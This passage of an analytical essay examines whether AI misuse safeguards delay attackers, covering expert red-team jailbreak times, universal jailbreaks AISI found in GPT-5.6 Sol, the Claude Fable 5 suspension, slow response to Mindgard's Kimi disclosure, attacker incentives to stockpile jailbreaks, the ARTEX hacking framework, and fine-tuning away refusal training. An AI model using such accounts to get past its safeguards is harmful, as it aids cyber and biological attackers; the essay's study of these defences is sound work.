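The result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is encouraging but harder to interpret. If three in every 1,000 random combinations worked on one of these models, a test of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of finding none, so the true share is probably lower. But an attacker needs only one working jailbreak, and an expert wouldn't choose combinations at random or use only documented techniques. FAR.AI calls its test a minimal standard and deliberately left out more complex and expensive attacks.

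### How AISI broke a model that FAR.AI could not

AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI confirms in its system card. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the safeguards. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave its abilities intact on public hacking benchmarks.

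FAR.AI checked whether combinations of known techniques worked, while AISI's experts searched for anything that would work on this particular system. OpenAI also let the AISI experts read its monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, and showed them in real time how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An attacker with ordinary access sees only that a request has failed and has to guess why.

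The versions they tested may also have differed. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI had reported, so those may no longer have worked on the public model. AISI still expects further red-teaming to find similar ones.

FAR.AI's result suggests that someone who collects jailbreaks from the internet would have little success against GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's result suggests that a well-funded group with its own experts would eventually succeed, though probably more slowly than AISI did.

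OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. It tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Without safeguards or a jailbreak, the model could solve 83.6% of them. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak let the model solve 10.0%, which fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system over more than a month, and OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. AISI's success shows that a system can go through this much testing and still have a universal jailbreak that experts can find within hours.

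OpenAI claims further progress with GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the improvement to new training techniques that make the model itself more robust. In a separate safety document, OpenAI says that Astra is also significantly harder to jailbreak over longer tasks, based on offline tests and internal and external attempts to break it.

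This is a large improvement if it holds up outside OpenAI's own tests. But a refusal rate on a given set of jailbreaks doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a new one, so it can't be compared with AISI's six or seven hours.

### From expert-hours to a delay

Expert-hours have to be converted to calendar time to show how long a safeguard delays an attacker. If open-weight models catch up in five months, that is roughly the most time safeguards can gain, and an expert working 40 hours a week puts in about 870 hours over that period. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break covers less than 1% of it. To hold off the same expert for one month, a safeguard would have to last about 170 hours, longer than any of the successful attacks described above took.

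Real attackers lose time to obstacles that red teams mostly avoid, such as having their accounts banned. OpenAI's outside testers worked through a special connection to the model that showed them the classifiers' labels. Many had also tested earlier OpenAI models and could reuse the knowledge and techniques they had developed. Measuring how much these advantages matter would require the same experts to attack similar systems with and without them. But even if attackers without them are ten times slower, seven hours becomes 70, which is less than two weeks of full-time work.

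How long a safeguard holds also depends on the number of attackers. If finding a jailbreak is mostly luck, and each of 100 experts would need seven hours on average, one of them will probably succeed within minutes. If everyone has to work through the same steps, 100 experts working separately will take as long as one. The actual time is probably somewhere in between. When one attacker succeeds, the others benefit only if that person shares or sells the jailbreak.

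Anthropic's test produced two very different measures of the same safeguard. The person who found the high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours, but all the participants together spent 1,736. The 30-hour figure leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so it makes the safeguard look weaker than it would be against a typical red-teamer. The total can make the safeguard look stronger than it is, because it may combine many short attempts. If 100 people contributed about 17 hours each, none of them would have worked long enough to find a jailbreak that takes 30 hours. Even 1,736 hours of work would take 100 attackers less than two weeks if each spent ten hours a week.

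Expert-hours are a poor guide to how long a safeguard will delay novices. Someone with no experience of jailbreaking might never find a universal jailbreak alone, but could copy a published one in minutes. Two safeguards that each take an expert seven hours to break could therefore delay novices by very different amounts, depending on whether the expert publishes the jailbreak.

The experts are also getting better. Davies, who calls attack time "a pretty rough metric", says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. A safeguard that took six hours to break in 2026 may therefore be stronger than one that took seven hours in 2025. But the time safeguards buy depends only on how long today's attackers need to break today's safeguards. If attackers and defenders improve equally fast, the delay stays the same.

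Automated attacks make expert-hours even harder to interpret, because an expert can start a search and leave it running. OpenAI's 700,000 hours of computing would take 1,000 chips about a month. At an assumed $1 per chip-hour, that would cost $700,000, which a government could afford but a typical novice could not. A measure of a safeguard's strength would have to count the computing as well as the expert's time.

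### What a successful attacker gets

An attacker who gets past a safeguard may still not get useful help. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that the compliance rates in its comparison do not show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could understand it. FAR.AI did not test how useful the answers would be to a real attacker. In Anthropic's tests, an answer could pass with only half the points that an unguarded model's answer scored, and the missing details might be the ones an attacker needs.

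Some jailbreaks also make a model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, its score on a multiple-choice test of advanced science fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four possible answers. A novice using the second jailbreak would often get wrong answers and might not know enough to recognize them.

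But attackers won't necessarily use such a damaging jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues expect that people can develop new ones that preserve more of a model's ability, and other tests suggest that they already have. AISI says that the answers it gets with its universal jailbreaks are almost as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards. OpenAI turned off blocking to test whether its best automated jailbreak made GPT-5.6 Sol less capable. With the jailbreak, the model solved 83.0% of the cybersecurity tasks, almost exactly as many as without it.

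How much a wrong answer slows an attacker also depends on the domain. A hacker can often test an exploit within minutes and ask the model to fix whatever went wrong. Someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks before discovering the mistake, and then has to get more answers past the safeguards to correct it. So if two safeguards take an expert equally long to break, the one against biological attacks will probably delay an attack longer than the one against cyberattacks.

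## Whether broken safeguards are repaired in time

Experts can find universal jailbreaks within hours or days, so much depends on how the developer responds. A company that runs its own model can change the safeguards at any time, and every user gets the new version at once. The argument's second premise is that developers repair a broken safeguard before misusers exploit the break widely.

The period of exposure is the time during which misusers can use a jailbreak on a live service. It starts when the first misuser has the jailbreak and ends when the developer's repair takes effect, so it has two parts:

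exposure = time until the developer learns of the jailbreak + time the repair then takes

Suppose a misuser finds a jailbreak on day 0. The developer notices on day 6 and repairs it on day 16, leaving 16 days of exposure. Either noticing on day 1 or finishing the repair in five days instead of ten would have cut the exposure to 11 days. If a friendly researcher finds the jailbreak first and the developer repairs it before any misuser has it, there is no exposure.

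Whether 11 days is short enough depends on the attack. A hacker might need the model for only an afternoon, while a novice working on a biological weapon would need answers for weeks or months. That is why Clymer and colleagues could give their hypothetical developer a month to act. Safeguards against hacking therefore need much faster repairs than those against biological weapons to give the same protection.

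### Finding and repairing a jailbreak

Developers learn of jailbreaks from their own monitoring and from outsiders. Monitoring can only detect a jailbreak that somebody is already using, so some exposure has already happened. A bug bounty can uncover a jailbreak before any misuser finds it. In June 2026 Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It also said it was setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

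Banning an account stops one person's misuse immediately, but the jailbreak still works. The same person may come back under another name, and anyone else who has the jailbreak can keep using it. A ban is most useful while the developer is still working on a repair.

Developers often repair a broken safeguard by retraining a classifier, which doesn't require changing the main model. *Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper, tested how well this can work when the developer has seen only a few examples of a new jailbreak.

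The researchers compared five methods, all of which start by automatically generating many more jailbreaks similar to the ones observed. In the most successful method, they then trained a classifier on the enlarged set to recognise such inputs. Given one example of each jailbreaking strategy, this method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks that differed from the examples by a factor of more than 15.

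If a jailbreak originally worked 60% of the time, a 240-fold reduction would leave it working 0.25% of the time and a 15-fold reduction 4%. An attacker who can try again would find 4% quite usable. The result is still impressive for a single example, and it suggests that a developer can respond before collecting many attacks. But the defenders started with that example, so the experiment didn't measure how long a developer would take to get one, which may be the longer part of the exposure.

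Developers can also repair every known jailbreak while others remain undiscovered. AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing, even though OpenAI made repairs between rounds. Under those conditions, quick repair can protect the public only if misusers search more slowly than AISI or get caught sooner.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented repair of a leading model's safeguards took place in June 2026, though in very unusual circumstances. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with its less guarded version, Claude Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

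Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relies largely on unnamed sources, describes what happened next. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies also contacted the government that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

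The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the models. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Over the following two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour the report described. On June 26 the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. These organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back the next day with the new classifier.

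Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The second claim matters because attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts probably wouldn't be independent, and 100 blocked requests from one account ought to attract attention. Anthropic gives no figure for variations on the technique, and *Rapid Response* found that retrained classifiers were weaker against variations.

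### Was there a serious break to repair?

The government treated Amazon's finding as a threat to national security. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. On this view, a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was more worrying than a large one in a weaker model's. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of dismissing the problem as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

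Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed nothing unique to its most capable models. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it says Amazon's technique only bypassed the blocks on those requests. It added that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 as of June 30.

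Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, sided with Anthropic after Anthropic showed her the report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. Anthropic says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

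Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report did little harm. If a model already available to anyone would produce the same code, an attacker didn't need to jailbreak Fable 5 to get it. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Officials may have been more concerned about what someone else could obtain by pushing the same technique further, and nobody can determine that by testing weaker models on the same vulnerabilities.

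### What the suspension shows about repair time

The case shows that a company can switch off a hosted model quickly. Users lost access about a day after Amazon first called the government and nine hours after the government's 1 p.m. deadline call. People could have misused the live service with Amazon's technique for at most a little over three days, from the release on Tuesday to the shutdown on Friday night.

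The episode shows much less about how fast Anthropic can repair a safeguard. The new classifier was ready within 18 days of the order, but that period also included negotiations with the government and outside testing, so the training may have taken only a few days. On the other hand, Anthropic's flagship product was offline, and the company had help from the government and the researchers who had found the flaw. A jailbreak reported through the usual channels may well get less attention.

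Nobody could exploit the jailbreak while Anthropic worked on it because the service was off, so the case does not show whether Anthropic would have repaired it before attackers used it. If Fable 5 had stayed online and the repair had taken equally long, attackers could have had 22 days to exploit the jailbreak, from June 9 to July 1. That might be tolerable for a biological jailbreak that unlocks a few answers, but it would be far too long for a serious cyber jailbreak.

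Developers also can't make a habit of suspending models. The order cut off every Fable 5 user, as well as the network defenders using Mythos 5, over a technique that may have given attackers nothing they didn't already have. The new classifier used for the repair also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging.

### Deciding which jailbreaks are urgent

When the government and Anthropic argued over Amazon's report, they had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its four criteria are capability gain and breadth, which describe what a jailbreak gives an attacker, and ease of weaponization and discoverability, which describe how soon it could become a real-world problem.

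| Criterion | Scores high if | Scores low if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | it significantly speeds up even experts in hacking | existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | it works on many targets or kinds of attack | it works only on narrow targets |
| Ease of weaponization | it works on the first or second try | it takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | it is widely known and available online | finding it takes specialist knowledge |

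The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. People applying the scale can raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it, such as a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to fix, or one that becomes much worse when combined with other known flaws.

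Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse. The first criterion is about expertise in hacking, and the second is about expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that needs a very skilled prompter but produces work that impresses a professional hacker would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

As in the Log4Shell example, a jailbreak's level can fall to 0 once other tools can do the same thing, so a developer with a long list of jailbreaks to fix can leave some until later. A fix can also become more urgent, because a jailbreak that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential scores zero for discoverability, and that score rises sharply if someone posts the jailbreak online.

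If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would probably be rated level 0. Officials who feared what else the technique might unlock could still have prolonged the dispute by arguing for a higher level under the rule that allows raising it.

The scale is meant to set how quickly a developer responds. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, but it sets no deadline for finishing the repair. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. A developer that wants to repair jailbreaks before misusers exploit them has to act well before they reach that class.

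### Kimi and a report without a reply

Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, responded far more slowly to a report of a jailbreak. In July 2026 Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, got past the safeguards of Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Both models then gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Mindgard also believed that a compromised K2.6 could let hackers run code on the computers hosting it and connect to the internet from there.

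*Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (bdnews24, 2026) summarises the BBC's report on Mindgard's disclosure to Moonshot. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and again a week later, then published its findings in a blog post on September 12. According to Mindgard, Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked it for comment in September, at least five weeks after the first email.

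Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. It told Mindgard that its models had refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests. Sixty-five days after the first email, on September 30, the company was still conducting an internal review.

The danger may have been smaller than it sounds. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* points out that Mindgard did not establish whether the advice would work. Mindgard also sells security testing, so it benefits from publicity about weak safeguards. But Moonshot couldn't have known how serious the problem was without reading and investigating the report, and the time a repair takes hardly matters if nobody responds to reports.

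Even a prompt reply would have protected only people using Moonshot's own service, because Kimi is an open-weight model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mindgard sent its first email on July 27. Moonshot can improve later versions, but it can't repair copies on other people's computers, so those copies will stay exposed indefinitely.

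Repairs at one company don't automatically help users of another company's models. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that a jailbreak Mindgard had shown to work on ChatGPT's image generator also worked on Grok. Developers also sometimes fail to fix a known weakness in their own next model. *Security Stress Test* found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor still worked unchanged on the new model.

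### Misuse before a repair

People misuse AI models for serious crimes, but the public record rarely shows whether a faster repair would have stopped them. In the closest example, Cambridge researchers found that the jihadist group Boko Haram had been using language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives. Its cells trained one another in jailbreaking, according to The Cognitive Revolution. A developer would most want to prevent this kind of sharing, because it makes one person's discovery available to many who could not have made it themselves. The account leaves out which jailbreaks the group used and how long they worked.

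Developers have also caught some misusers. The Cognitive Revolution mentions that Google detected and disrupted an attacker who had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* notes that Anthropic recently said it had disrupted attempts to use one of its models to support biological weapons development. These cases show that monitoring sometimes works, but neither account includes how much help the misusers got before they were stopped, and there is no record of misusers whom nobody caught.

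In other cases there may have been no jailbreak to repair. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the man behind the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion of January 2025 used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives, and that a 16-year-old spent months refining plans with a chatbot before an attack on a Finnish school that May. It mentions no jailbreak in either case. If a model answers a dangerous question asked directly, the developer has no unusual technique to detect and may not learn of the problem until after an attack.

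There is evidence of misuse, some of it involving jailbreaks, but no well-documented case of a known jailbreak doing serious damage while the developer was repairing it. This may mean that repairs are usually fast enough, but it may also mean that few capable attackers have tried yet or that some are waiting.

### Attackers who save their jailbreaks

An attacker with a good jailbreak has a reason to save it for later, because using it makes the developer more likely to notice and fix it, and a more capable model will probably come out within months. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post, argues that some attackers may be holding back their best jailbreaks for this reason, and that people may be overestimating today's safeguards as a result.

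In the post's simple model, the chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every h months, because the developer improves its safeguards, someone else finds and reports the jailbreak, or it fails on newer models. Meanwhile, AI capabilities double every t months, so a jailbreak that still works becomes more valuable.

The simplest version assumes that the value of a working jailbreak doubles every t months as well. After a wait of w months, its expected value, as a multiple of its value today, is

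2^(w/t) × 2^(−w/h)

This grows with w whenever h is greater than t, so waiting pays if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than the doubling time.

Suppose the value of a working jailbreak doubles every four months. If the half-life of a jailbreak is eight months, an attacker who waits eight months has a 50% chance of still having one that works, and it would be worth four times as much. Its expected value is twice what it is today, so the attacker does better to wait. If the half-life is two months, a jailbreak held for four months has a 25% chance of still working and would be worth twice as much. Its expected value is half what it is today, so the attacker does better to use it now.

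This version has an odd consequence. If waiting pays at all, it pays forever, and the attacker never uses the jailbreak. The blog post avoids this by making a more cautious assumption, that each doubling of capability adds the same amount of value. A jailbreak worth $100 today is worth $200 after one doubling, $300 after two and $400 after three. The expected value is then

(1 + w/t) × 2^(−w/h)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

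w = h / ln 2 − t

or zero if that is negative. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, waiting pays once h is more than 0.69 times t. In the example with a half-life of eight months, the best wait is about seven and a half months, and the expected gain is 50%. With a half-life of two months, the attacker should still act at once. The two versions give different advice only when h is between 0.69t and t, and in that range waiting adds at most about 6% to the expected value.

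The post uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, based on estimates by the research organisation METR of the length of tasks AI models can complete. At that rate, attackers would have a reason to wait if unused jailbreaks had a half-life of more than about three months. Nobody seems to have measured that half-life. For comparison, the post cites an estimate that previously unknown software flaws survive for a median of about five years before someone discovers and discloses them. Jailbreaks of well-defended models probably don't last nearly that long, since developers keep replacing both the models and the classifiers. For example, Anthropic's final classifier design works quite differently from its 2025 design, and a jailbreak tailored to the old one might well fail on the new one.

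The model also leaves out several things that would make attackers less patient. If ten groups hold the same jailbreak, each has to worry that another will use it first and expose it. Some attackers need money now, or expect the police to catch them. Crimes that require longer AI tasks aren't necessarily more valuable, so the value of a jailbreak may stop growing in some domains. The post acknowledges that its assumption about value could be wrong in either direction. It offers no direct evidence of stockpiling, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are doing it.

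Even a few such groups would weaken the second premise. A developer's monitoring can't detect a jailbreak that nobody is using, so a developer could fix every reported jailbreak within a day and still know little about the ones attackers have stored. Attackers who wait do less harm with today's models. But when a model with a truly dangerous capability comes out, an attacker whose stored jailbreak still works can use it on the first day. The safeguard provides no delay against that attacker until the developer detects the attack and repairs the flaw.

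## Whether attackers can turn to an unguarded model

The third premise is that attackers who can't get past one company's safeguards have no equally capable model with weaker safeguards to turn to. If they do have one, safeguards delay them only as long as it takes to break the least guarded model. Suppose five companies sell models that can all write the same exploit. An expert would need a month to break the safeguards on any of the first four models, but only an hour to break those on the fifth. The expert is then delayed by an hour, even if the other four companies make their safeguards ten times stronger. Real companies' safeguards also differ widely, as FAR.AI's leaderboard shows.

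A company acting alone can therefore delay the misuse only of abilities that no less guarded model has.

### The models behind the attacks of late 2026

Some hackers now use software that lets them swap one AI model for another. In July 2026 a developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Criminals and state-backed groups soon began using it on systems without the owners' permission. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX has no AI model of its own. Its documentation suggests it can connect to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and many other providers, so an attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another.

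The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes an alert about ARTEX that the FBI issued on November 13. The copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled ran mostly on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributed this to the models' capabilities, their relatively low cost and their "lack of observable guardrails" for this kind of work. The attackers may have used DeepSeek's own service, another company's copy of the model or a copy they ran themselves. In any of these cases, they could choose almost any model and mostly chose one with little to prevent this use.

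The security company CrowdStrike found the same preference in a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda. The group used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight, and CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine of them. According to iTnews, the group relied mainly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

Some attackers still use well-guarded models. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that CrowdStrike found someone had used ARTEX alongside Claude in a campaign against South Korean financial institutions. The attacker may have jailbroken Claude, or may have asked it only for work that looked harmless. Amazon described another campaign, in which attackers stole companies' credentials for AI services and used them to run agents that searched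 for more credentials. Banning a stolen account does little to stop an attacker who has many others.

Three governments or government bodies disclosed AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, and none has said which model the attackers used. The European Commission detected the first attack on October 22 and took several applications offline. In Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026), a Commission spokesperson says the attackers misused a publicly available AI tool, but does not name it. Politico reported that CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity service, had detected ARTEX. Even if the attackers used ARTEX, the model is still unknown, because ARTEX can run on many different models.

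Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its online export-permit system on November 25. BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says* reports that the breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents. The government blamed "AI-enabled tools" without naming them or the attackers. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) notes that the government's statement did not link the activity to the attacks in Europe.

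In the same week, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took some online services down after an attack. According to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the government has not identified those tools either.

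Without knowing which models the attackers used, we can't treat these three attacks as evidence for or against any company's safeguards. According to IBTimes UK, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that the wider wave of AI-assisted attacks since September exploited weaknesses that were not new, with tools that gave attackers nothing ordinary hackers lacked. But the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper. Microsoft, which has seen Chinese and North Korean state groups adopt ARTEX, also says that the framework introduces no new techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

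If that is right, attackers don't need the best hosted models for this kind of hacking, and the third premise is already false for it. Safeguards on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra may still be preventing worse attacks that would require abilities DeepSeek's models don't have.

### How far open-weight models lag

How long attackers go without those abilities depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The most careful measurement of this lag for hacking is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave both kinds of model the same tests, matched each open-weight model with a closed one that did about as well, and counted the months between their releases.

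The first test had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities and cryptography. The easiest needed only some technical background, and the hardest usually needed at least ten years of cybersecurity experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models generally attempted it ten times.

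| Open-weight model | Test | Comparison with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | matched Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

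AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones implies a lag of more than seven months, because Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and wasn't the best closed model at hacking. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked the hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. The evidence that the lag has narrowed is therefore better for short tasks than for whole attacks, and it comes from only two recent models.

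The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The difference between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 was smaller, at $15.17 against $6.12. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its costs may have differed.

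Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got around its refusals. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the open-weight models can do, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warns that its results cover only hacking.

The study describes how far behind open-weight models were and doesn't predict the next lag. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the usual lag of four to seven months applied to them, an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared between August and November.

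### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, three months after those jumps, and it did not match the leading models. UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. They also tested whether models could turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working exploits. The best models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 never did. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released K3's weights.

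An attacker could make up for K3's low success rate on the network attack by trying again. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most capable closed models completed it in six and seven. If K3's true success rate is 10% and each run is independent, an attacker would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. With a model that succeeds 60% of the time, three runs would be enough. On a real network, though, failed runs might alert defenders, which the simulation didn't have. With exploits, more attempts might not help K3 at all, since it didn't gain full control in any of the 41 cases.

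K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task, so in July 2026 the third premise was false for attacks on small, poorly defended networks. It still held for the hardest exploits, at least for K3. UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate the gap in months. K3 trailed rivals that were already three months old, so its lag could be four months or twelve.

Estimates of the general lag vary as well. The research organisation Epoch AI puts it at about four months, while CAISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier across a range of benchmarks. AISI estimated that the model was five months behind on short hacking tasks. Neither general estimate can replace a test of the task an attacker needs help with.

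The lag may be short partly because companies copy from one another through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of using "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation" on US models since 2024. If this has helped them catch up, US developers could lengthen the lag by finding and closing the accounts involved. Closing them would delay even people waiting for an open-weight equivalent, whereas most safeguards on a hosted model delay only the people trying to misuse that model.

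### What is known about biology

Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for biological misuse. Mindgard got Kimi to give advice on biological weapons, which is evidence that Kimi's safeguards are weak but not that its advice was as good as a leading closed model's. To measure the lag, researchers would have to test both kinds of model on the same biological tasks, preferably with novices using them, and compare how much each one helps.

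A company's safeguards on its chatbot don't restrict a separate, specialised biological model that anyone can download. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that people concerned with biosecurity used to distinguish two AI risks. Chatbots could give novices knowledge that only experts had before, while biological models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, could let experts do things that were previously impossible.

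General and specialised models are becoming harder to separate. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general models could design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. The latest matched or beat specialised models on most of its computer-based tests, though they were clearly weaker at predicting a protein's complete structure. These are OpenAI's own results, and in the laboratory work specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose which designs to test. If the results hold up, safeguards on hosted models will cover some work that used to need a specialised tool, but anyone with a computer will be able to do the same work once open-weight general models catch up.

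### Why safeguards don't survive a download

Refusal training is the only one of the usual safeguards that comes with a downloaded model. People can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on examples they choose. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper on open-weight models, reports that safeguards applied after the main training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, each of which adjusts the model's parameters slightly.

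These safeguards are fragile because refusal training teaches a model to refuse requests without removing the dangerous knowledge. Someone who fine-tunes the refusals away doesn't have to teach the model any biology or hacking. Developers who want safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded can either try to make the training harder to undo, which is called tamper resistance, or keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place.

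*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tried the second option by removing text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, from the training data of several language models. The filtered models kept their general abilities but did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. They still did badly after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than a hundred times as many as most earlier safeguards could withstand. The fine-tuning used 300 million tokens (units of text), enough to fill a couple of thousand books, and a novice would find it hard to assemble that much suitable material.

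This is the best evidence that an open-weight model can have a lasting safeguard, but the models were much smaller than the leading ones. Filtering had a more modest effect when Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, and its useful abilities survived. On a test where guessing scores 25%, that would be roughly like falling from 55% to 45%, so the model still knew a good deal about these weapons.

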